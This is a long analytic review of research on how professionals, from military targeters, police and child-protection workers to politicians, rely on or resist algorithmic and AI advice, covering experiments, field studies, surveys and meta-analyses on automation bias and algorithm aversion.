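The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days.

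US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that it had struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and credited AI-assisted systems for the pace, according to Responsible Statecraft. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Individual decisions may have taken longer, since many teams can work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. Careful review of each target at that pace would have needed a large staff or a lot of work in advance.

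On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. That count comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, in a partisan newsletter relaying a Bloomberg investigation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

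Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. The public account of AI's role therefore rests largely on what unnamed officials told reporters.

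David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but this would not show that people relied on Maven to a sensible degree, since the mammogram readers who accepted wrong suggestions also made the final decisions.

Outdated data could have led to the same strike without any AI, since a human analyst might also have nominated the site if the records still listed it as military. In that case, relying on the system would have mattered mainly if it replaced a check that would have caught the error, such as comparing the record with a recent photograph. Staffing cuts could have removed that check regardless of what anyone thought of the software. Erfan describes the system as doing work that once took human analysts hours, which suggests that all three causes may have operated together, with fewer people, older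 data and a tool that made it possible to go ahead anyway.

To judge how much overreliance contributed, investigators would need to know what the officers saw on their screens, how long they had and whether newer images were available. It would also help to know how many of Maven's other recommendations the same officers rejected that day, and whether they checked targets more closely when human analysts had nominated them. Without those facts, Minab shows that a terrible error can get through a process involving both AI and people, but not how often officers accept bad recommendations or whether they would have treated a colleague's recommendation differently.

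Military crews with very little time to think have made fatal errors both by overriding automated systems and by deferring to them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In 2003, the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

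The Patriot example also shows why experiments on individuals can miss part of the problem. A soldier who follows a standing instruction to leave a system on automatic may never weigh its advice. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about newer systems, arguing that if senior officers write procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are responsible for the error. They suggest testing this with whole teams in a laboratory, because surveying people individually leaves out the orders they would be under.

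## Civil servants, elected politicians and heads of government

There is less evidence on more senior public officials. Researchers have tested civil servants, police officers and child-protection workers, sometimes on real cases. Elected politicians have answered surveys about AI and taken part in an experiment on how they respond to evidence, but that evidence did not come from an AI. For ministers, heads of government and senior commanders, there are only anecdotes, mostly from their own remarks to journalists.

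### Advice that fits what an official already thinks

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. Participants made a decision about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, members of the public followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's. The researchers describe this as an absence of automation bias, but as in the Israeli targeting experiments, a comparison with human advice can't rule out that bias.

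The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this did not clearly depend on whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Such selective use can make a fair algorithm unfair in practice. Suppose an algorithm warns about 10 of every 100 teachers in each of two ethnic groups and is equally accurate for both. If a school acts on six of the ten warnings about minority teachers and four of the ten about the others, minority teachers will be 50% more likely to face action, and an audit of the algorithm alone would not detect the disparity.

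The Dutch civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, and this time there was no sign of selective use. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a biased algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused thousands of families. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for civil servants elsewhere, or for Dutch civil servants in the future.

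In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked whether police officers prefer advice that matches their professional judgment. They had 124 Dutch officers read up to three descriptions of a crime and choose one of two places to go to cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would expect to be right. People who rob cash machines, for example, almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so one of the places in that scenario was near the motorway. The AI recommended the expected or the unexpected place at random, and gave a short reason for its choice in about half of the cases. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

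| Recommended place | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The one officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The one they would not expect | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they expected them, by about 0.38 points after adjustment. Giving a reason for the recommendation made no clear difference to trust. Unexpected recommendations still scored almost 5 out of 7, above the midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already think.

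The experiment provides less evidence about whether officers followed the advice. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of going where the AI recommended. At that rate, a difference of 0.38 points would raise the chance of following a recommendation from 50% to only about 52%. Even this link may not mean that trust changed any decisions, because an officer who already planned to wait by the motorway would tend both to trust an AI that recommended the motorway and to go there. Another group of officers received no recommendation, and their choices could have shown where officers would go unaided, but the researchers left this group out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses.

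Selten and colleagues call the officers' preference confirmation bias, but it could also be sensible. If experience tells an officer that robbers nearly always take the motorway, an AI's recommendation to go somewhere else is some evidence that the AI is unreliable. The scenarios had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the officers' scepticism would have led to fewer arrests. The AI also gave only one-sentence reasons. In the robbery scenario, its reason for sending officers to the unexpected place was that this would stop suspects escaping into the neighbouring town, which an officer could have worked out from the map.

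### When the scores were wrong in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. The score combined the risk that a child would have to be removed from home with the risk that someone would report the family again. When the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", but a call worker could still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

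For some time, database errors replaced certain facts about families with zeros in the model's input. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the call workers saw and did. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant showing false scores to people deciding whether to protect a child.

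The call workers clearly took the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after they got it, but they chose different ones. Among reports that warranted the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers also followed the tool less often when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better still when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions were often justified. When scores were too high, workers showed little sign of correcting the error except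 at the top of the scale.

The workers may not have noticed anything odd about the faulty scores. The correct score came from records that they could look up themselves. Even without spotting the mistake, a worker who read the records, listened to the caller and gave the displayed score only some weight would end up closer to the correct score than to the faulty one. In the terms of the judge-adviser experiment, the workers had their own first estimate, and the fault didn't affect it.

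The 57% figure is also consistent with some automation bias. Before the tool was introduced, workers screened in 58% of the reports that warranted the label. With the tool, they screened in almost the same share of less risky reports that carried the label by mistake. The false label, or the need for a supervisor's approval, may have led workers to screen in some of those reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not observe what workers would have done with the same reports if the scores had been correct.

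The researchers think it helped that workers still had access to the full records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The second advantage won't last, because every new recruit now learns the job with a score on the screen. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault by showing, for instance, that a well-known family had been scored as if it had no history, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

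### A score that helped without being obeyed

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a Colorado county that tested whether a similar score makes children safer. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to review new reports. They have minutes to discuss each one, and send an investigator in about 30% of cases. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see a risk score for only a randomly chosen group of families. The trial covered 4,681 children.

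The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of less than 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. Managers encouraged but did not require teams to look at the score. The teams' notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can signal abuse or neglect into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose cases came with a score, which is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so this result is less certain than the size of the trial might suggest. The score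 seemed to help most with the worst cases. Children were about 60% less likely to be in the top 1% of the index when teams had the score, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. They chose different families, investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Someone who measured only how closely decisions followed the score might have concluded that the score made no difference, as with the university admissions officers.

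This is probably because the score saved the teams work. About 70% of the families had a history with the agency, which someone in the meeting had to look up and interpret. The score summarised that history in one number. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and found signs that teams with a score paid more attention to matters it left out, such as whether the family's circumstances had changed. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

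The workers also knew that the score did not account for the new allegation, and their training included examples of why that mattered. State law requires an investigation if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, even though a child with no history might get a low score. A child with a long history might get a 20, but the team should not investigate if what the caller describes isn't abuse or neglect. The score and the phone call were separate evidence, unlike the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading in the chest X-ray experiment.

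Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with a score did better than the score alone would have done, and better than a rule requiring an investigation above some threshold. They could not test this directly, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide. Group discussion may also have mattered, since the teams had to decide unanimously and colleagues could object if a member misread the score.

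### What elected politicians say about AI

Elected officials seldom handle individual cases, so the usual experiments suit them poorly. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 American local officials in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They asked whether officials supported AI for various public purposes. Net support is the share in favour minus the share against:

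| Use of AI | Net support |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45% |
| Watching military targets | +38% |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20% |
| Responding to emergency calls | +18% |
| Use of military force | −12% |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25% |
| General monitoring of the population | −27% |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32% |

Officials liked AI for gathering information and planning, but mostly disliked it for deciding what happens to a particular person, including themselves. The clearest example is the 50-point gap between their support for using AI to watch a military target and their support for using it in decisions to use force. However, they also opposed general monitoring, even though it is a way of gathering information.

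Officials who already used AI at home or at work supported more of these uses. A survey taken at one time can't show whether familiarity makes people comfortable with AI or whether people who are already comfortable with it are more likely to use it.

Supporting a technology as policy is also different from relying on it. Horowitz and Kahn asked the same officials whether they supported self-driving cars and whether they would ride in one. About 39% were more supportive of the cars as policy than they were willing to ride in them, and only 10% were the other way round. An official who votes to buy an AI system for the planning department may likewise be less willing to take its advice.

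An experiment that did not involve AI comes closest to testing how politicians take advice. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes the experiment, which recruited 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors, council members and school board officials. Each saw evidence on two of four policies: rent control, cash assistance, "stand your ground" self-defence laws, and focused deterrence, a strategy for reducing crime. The researchers randomly assigned either strong evidence, from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme.

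Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence had almost no effect. The politicians' ideology sometimes affected how convincing they found the evidence. For example, conservatives were less persuaded than others by the strong evidence on cash assistance. Ideology made little difference on two of the four policies.

These politicians changed their minds and responded to the quality of the evidence, as calibrated reliance requires. But they were probably unusually receptive. The researchers emailed invitations using a database of more than 15,000 local officials. If they wrote to all of them, fewer than 2% took part, and politicians who volunteer for a university survey about policy may care more about research than those who don't. Council members can also lose an election by voting for rent control, a risk they don't face when answering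 a survey.

The researchers tested only real evidence, so the result may not carry over to AI. A chatbot can describe a small study as if it were a large one, or cite one that doesn't exist, which would mislead a politician who rightly gives more weight to strong evidence. The BCG consultants faced a similar difficulty when GPT-4 answered their doubts with more statistics.

There appears to be no published experiment that measured whether elected politicians took advice from an AI. In the nearest one, researchers at Cornell University used AI to write advocacy emails to state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. A legislator who replies to such an email believes that it came from a voter and is worth answering, but may not be persuaded by it.

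Parliaments have tried AI, but not in ways that would fill the gap. In 2021 the Finnish parliament held an experimental hearing with GPT-3, an early language model, as an expert witness. *Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) treats the event as mainly symbolic. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI* recounts that the British Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat criticised colleagues for using ChatGPT to draft speeches and warned them against handing their judgment to machines. An MP might use a chatbot only for the style of a speech or might let it choose the arguments, and nobody outside the MP's office can tell which.

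### Ministers, a prime minister and a general

Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. He did not name a decision that a chatbot had changed, and his spokesman said he did not share sensitive information with the chatbots. His remarks drew a swift public backlash. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

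Kristersson's questions seemed good. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution with an adviser that tends to agree with its user. But it still matters whether he ever acted on the opposite view or just felt reassured that he had considered everything.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT queries of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

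Only the first of those questions had much to do with policy, and nothing in the record shows that the answer changed any policy. Looking up a definition is closer to using an encyclopaedia than to taking advice. The story drew interest partly because the release suggested that a minister's chatbot conversations could become public like other official records.

The third case is Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea. He told reporters in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately", and that he was using AI to help think through decisions that affected his soldiers and their readiness. He gave no example of a decision that AI had changed, and did not say that he had used a chatbot to direct operations. Critics worried about a commander relying on a product known for flattering its users.

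Kristersson, Taylor and Kyle held very different jobs, and all three chose to consult a chatbot, which shows that some senior people are willing to use AI. It doesn't show how much they relied on it. Nobody recorded what Kristersson or Taylor thought before asking, so their decisions can't be compared with a first estimate. Even Kyle's record contains only the questions and answers, not his opinion before or after.

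The cases are also a poor guide to how common the practice is. Kristersson and Taylor volunteered the information, and Kyle's department had to release it. A list of such cases would omit leaders who use a chatbot every day without saying so, as well as those who tried one once and found it useless.

Leaders may also receive AI's advice through their staff. ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace* reports on a survey of about 2,000 American state and local government employees. Many were using AI tools in their daily work, often without formal direction. If the same is true in national ministries, ministers who never use a chatbot may still read briefings written with the help of one. Like the executives in Hill's account of lost caveats, they might have no way of knowing.

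### What voters will accept

The reaction to Kristersson was in line with what British and Japanese voters had said in a survey nine months earlier. In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues asked people how far they supported two uses of AI in politics, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These are the averages for the 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents who answered every question in the analysis:

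| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Respondents in both countries preferred having AI assist with decisions to letting it make them, but support was low even for assistance. Almost half of the British respondents did not support assistance at all, and nearly four in five completely rejected letting AI or robots decide. The low support for assistance is striking because the question said the decisions would be "better". Respondents who accepted that premise were rejecting an improvement, although many may not have believed it.

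The British distinguished much more sharply than the Japanese did between AI that assists politicians and AI that replaces their judgment. The distinction was sharper still among British graduates, who were more favourable than other Britons to AI that assists MPs and, once the researchers took general attitudes to AI into account, less favourable to AI that replaces MPs' judgment. In both countries, people who trusted the government were more willing to let politicians use AI as an assistant. Support was also higher among people who thought AI was beneficial and lower among those who found it frightening.

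The analysis excluded about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese sample because they skipped a question or answered "don't know". The averages therefore leave out many people without a settled view, who may be the easiest to win over or alarm. The survey also did not ask whether respondents would vote against a politician for consulting a chatbot, and someone who rates the idea 2 out of 5 may still care far more about taxes when voting.

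If politicians do expect voters to punish them, it is hard to predict how this affects their reliance on algorithms. Kentucky's bail judges seemed to be shielded from blame by a recommendation that the legislature had endorsed, but a prime minister who blamed a bad decision on ChatGPT would probably make matters worse. Politicians therefore have as much reason to follow a chatbot's advice secretly as to be cautious about following it.

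## What moves professionals towards or away from deference

Fear of blame and some other conditions have different effects in different jobs. Some conditions have more effect on which advice people accept than on how much they accept. The last column of the table shows how well experiments or field data have isolated each condition.

| Condition | Effect on deference | Professions in which it was seen | Strength of evidence |
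|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative is one's own judgment, not another adviser | Lowers it | National security (little weight given to any adviser) | Strong for the public, weak for professionals |
| People see the algorithm make mistakes | Lowers it overall, but may make it more selective | Few direct tests in any profession | Strong for the public, weak for professionals |
| The system performs steadily | People miss more of its failures | Aviation (simulated flight tasks) | Moderate |
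| Confidence in one's own skill | Lowers it | Radiology | Strong for the public, moderate for professionals |
| Actual expertise | Usually protects against wrong advice | Radiology, primary care, the military; not endoscopy | Moderate |
| Ability to check the advice | Makes it more selective | Child protection, radiology | Moderate, mostly indirect |
| Heavy workload or little time | Mixed | Radiology, prescribing, the military | Weak |
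| Fear of blame | Favours whichever choice is easier to defend | Judges | Moderate for the effect of official recommendations, weak for blame as the cause |
| Power to adjust the output | Raises it | None tested directly | Strong for the public |
| Explanations | Little effect on average | Police, radiology | Moderate |
| A recommendation or argument instead of a number | Probably raises it | Judges, consultants, doctors | Moderate for recommendations, weak for arguments |
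| Goals other than accuracy | Lowers it | Retail managers, judges | Fairly strong |

### Oneself, a peer or an expert

People are more willing to choose an algorithm over another person than over themselves, as the 88% and 66% figures from the airline task showed. It also matters who the other person is. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 comparisons between people's responses to AI and their responses to a human in the same role. To combine results from different scales, they used a measure called Cohen's d:

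**d = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation of the responses**

The average was −0.21, a small aversion by the comparison standard. If responses follow a bell curve, someone responding to the AI would be more favourable than someone responding to the human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

The paper's supplementary results, *Descriptive Statistics*, give an average of −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. This difference helps explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation, since most of their participants compared an algorithm with people like themselves. The pattern also fits the Israeli personnel who preferred intelligence officers to an AI system, but not the Dutch civil servants, who followed an algorithm about as readily as a human expert.

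Professionals usually compare the algorithm with their own judgment, so their confidence in that judgment matters more than their opinion of software. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. Expertise can therefore reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance in the same person, and the net effect depends on how often the system is wrong.

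### Who is better, the person or the AI?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest pooled study of whether people use AI well. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (a measure close to Cohen's d that corrects for small samples). But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

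The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time in each of several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

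A rough calculation supports the suggestion, assuming that people and the AI made errors independently and that people kept any answer the two agreed on. In the hotel task, people chose correctly in about 60% of the disagreements in which one side was right. They would have done better by always siding with the AI, which was right in 69% of them. In the bird task, people chose correctly in about 86% of such disagreements, far more than the 61% they would have got right by always trusting themselves.

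The combination fell short mainly in tasks that required choosing among fixed options (−0.27). In tasks such as writing or making images, it did better, by 0.19, but that figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Whether participants were experts made no significant difference. People's overrides tended to do harm in tasks where AI outperformed them, and AI has improved so much since these experiments that it now outperforms people at more tasks.

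### Learning when to trust the advice

To choose well between their own answer and the AI's, people need some way to learn when each is right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

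With that feedback, the human and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.12, and without it they did worse by 0.17, although neither figure clearly differs from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, they did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it. The 0.30 gain comes from only 24 comparisons, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may be responsible. Still, an explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who can find out whether explanations of that kind tend to be right.

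This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that feedback put people off a better model, because feedback can lower reliance overall and still help people judge when to rely on a model. In their first study, participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten official forecasts, so anyone who had learned that the model was good with some students and poor with others could not use that knowledge. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, cites research in which people who had encountered a system's errors in training checked its later output more.

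Explanations alone have had little effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed performance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a model. Half saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other facts affected the model's predictions. The charts did not significantly increase the share who chose to use the model. The Dutch police officers' trust also did not clearly change when an AI gave reasons.

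Evidence that people can check looks more useful than a description of how the system works. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County had the family's records, and the radiologists who diagnosed picture cases with GPT-4 could compare its reasoning with the image. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring software in which rating several factors separately reduced automation bias compared with giving a single overall score. A recruiter can check a rating for experience against the applicant's CV, but has nothing to check an overall score of 4 out of 5 against.

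### Why steady systems lead to missed errors

People can stop checking a system because it has worked reliably for a long time. Researchers on automation call this complacency. In the classic experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

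After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. When watching for failures was their only task, people noticed them very well with either routine. A likely explanation is that people with several tasks put their attention where they expect it to be useful, so they keep checking a routine that changes but settle into a habit with a constant one.

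Some people in the constant group had a poor routine, so the experiment tested steadiness as much as accuracy. Later work addresses accuracy more directly. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people consistently made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

This doesn't mean that a less accurate system is safer. The number of errors that get through depends on two things:

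**errors that get through = system's error rate × share of its errors that people miss**

Suppose one system is wrong in 1% of cases and people miss 80% of its errors, while another is wrong in 10% of cases and people miss 40%. Errors get through in 0.8% of cases with the first system and 4% with the second, so the more accurate system lets through one-fifth as many errors even though people are much less alert when using it. Varying a system's accuracy would reduce errors only if its average accuracy stayed about the same. Complacency matters most when the rare failures are also the most serious, or when an employer has justified using a system on the grounds that a person checks it.

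The evidence on workload is less consistent than that experiment suggests. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. But *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, harder tasks and interruptions did not affect how often people missed errors or followed wrong alerts.

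Heavy workload can also lead people to ignore advice. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's findings with their own that they stopped using them in their final judgments. Busy people probably copy or ignore advice depending on which takes less effort. A target list that needs only a click is easy to approve, but a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to look at the scan again before accepting its answer.

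### Blame, control and other goals

Whether professionals defer depends partly on the blame they expect after a mistake, which may differ from their formal responsibility. The judges in Kentucky remained responsible for their decisions, but they could point to the legislature's recommendation if one went wrong. Reminding people of their responsibility may do little, since it gives them a reason to look for errors but doesn't help them find any. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, telling users that the final decision was theirs did not reduce automation bias.

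People are more willing to use an algorithm when they keep some control over it. Bohlen and colleagues repeated Dietvorst and colleagues' test with bike rentals, and again more people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions. *Descriptive Statistics* reports a pooled average response of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy; the second figure is not clearly different from zero. Most professionals can already override their software, so this source of resistance should be weaker for them than for participants who had to accept a model's forecasts unchanged.

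Professionals may also depart from an algorithm's advice because they have a goal it does not account for. Zara's managers wanted to clear their stock, and Virginia's judges wanted to be lenient with young offenders. Better predictions or more trust in the software would not have changed those decisions much. To get more agreement, an employer or legislature would have to change the goal of either the system or its users.

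### Numbers, recommendations and arguments

A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no new prediction, as one seems to have done in Kentucky. Unlike a numerical prediction, the recommendation gave judges a default, a signal of what the legislature wanted, and protection from blame.

When advice comes with an argument, people can judge it on its content. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested this with 642 online participants and moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* column. One group read only the dilemmas, and 72.6% of its answers favoured advice from a human expert over advice from an AI such as ChatGPT. Another group read both the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, correctly labelled, and preferred the columnist's 53.2% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred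 the columnist's 46.3% of the time.

The label therefore lowered the preference for GPT-4's advice by about 7 percentage points. Seeing the advice seems to have had a larger effect, but the question also changed, from whose advice participants would prefer to receive to which piece of advice was more useful. Participants had nothing at stake and did not have to act on the advice.

Errors may be harder to spot in a well-written argument. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study testing this directly. A direct test would present professionals with the same conclusions in different forms (a number, a recommendation or an argument), with some of the conclusions wrong.

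### Has aversion weakened since chatbots became common?

Aversion to AI weakened before most people had used a chatbot. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average response to AI was −0.42 in research from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and the included papers end in 2023, so chatbots can't explain much of the change. Later researchers may also have studied different tasks or better systems.

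Between the earlier and later periods, aversion to AI disappeared only in people's judgments of its competence or performance, which went from −0.31 to 0.02. Feelings about AI improved more, from −0.60 to −0.17, but stayed negative. Behaviour, such as choosing or using AI, went from −0.32 to −0.19. In the later period, people rated AI about as highly as a human but were still a little less likely to choose it, which is another gap between trust and reliance.

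Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, reached a similar overall figure of −0.15 from 287 comparisons. After allowing for other differences between the studies, they found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. It was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans at the task, 0.36 higher when participants earned extra for doing well and 0.28 higher for general-purpose AI than for specialised systems. It was 0.34 lower when the AI acted on its own instead of advising. A general-purpose chatbot that people consider very capable and that only gives advice has three of the features that went with higher acceptance. But chatbots also use human-like language, and acceptance was 0.38 lower for AI that imitated human looks or language. Few of the studies tested a similar chatbot.

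People may resist AI in matters they consider personal, even when they think it is more capable than humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports on a third analysis, of 163 studies, by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need to account for individual circumstances. They liked it for detecting fraud but resisted it for therapy, job interviews and diagnosis. Many of them were imagining themselves as the patient or the applicant, so a doctor or recruiter may feel differently about software that assesses someone else.

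The pooled results are also less reliable than their large samples make them look. Qin, Lu and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found the reverse, with an average of −0.83 for robots, based on 13 comparisons, and −0.24 for algorithms. Both teams pooled studies of the same question, so their opposite results probably depend as much on which studies they chose as on the robots.

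### Problems with the research

Researchers have tended to expect aversion, as did those who tried to predict the results of the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues. This expectation also shapes what they count as success. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found that these methods worked, with an average effect of 0.23. But using an algorithm more improves decisions only if the algorithm is better than people's own judgment and they accept the right advice. In an experiment that measured only use, a change that made people accept all of the algorithm's advice would look like a success.

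Most of the evidence also comes from imagined situations. Only 7 of the 287 comparisons Li and colleagues collected came from real-world settings. Of the 440 comparisons in *Descriptive Statistics*, 21 came from the field and 52 from studies that gave participants an incentive to answer carefully. Zehnle and colleagues say that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the simple comparisons in their supplementary results give this little support. The average effect was −0.25 in the field and −0.21 elsewhere.

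Few of the pooled studies come from the fields where these professionals work. Medicine supplied 16 of the 440 comparisons, and law and the public sector supplied four each. Studies that recruit professionals are often small. The mammogram experiment had 27 radiologists, the Barrett's study had four experts, and 61 national security professionals completed every task. With samples this small, a study can easily miss a real difference between experts and novices, or make a chance difference look important.

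Simulated systems cause another difficulty, because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure its effect. Frequent errors, like those in the mammogram experiment, exaggerate how often doctors would be misled in practice. Such errors could also make doctors more alert than they would be after a thousand correct suggestions, and the experiment would then understate how likely they are to miss a rare error.

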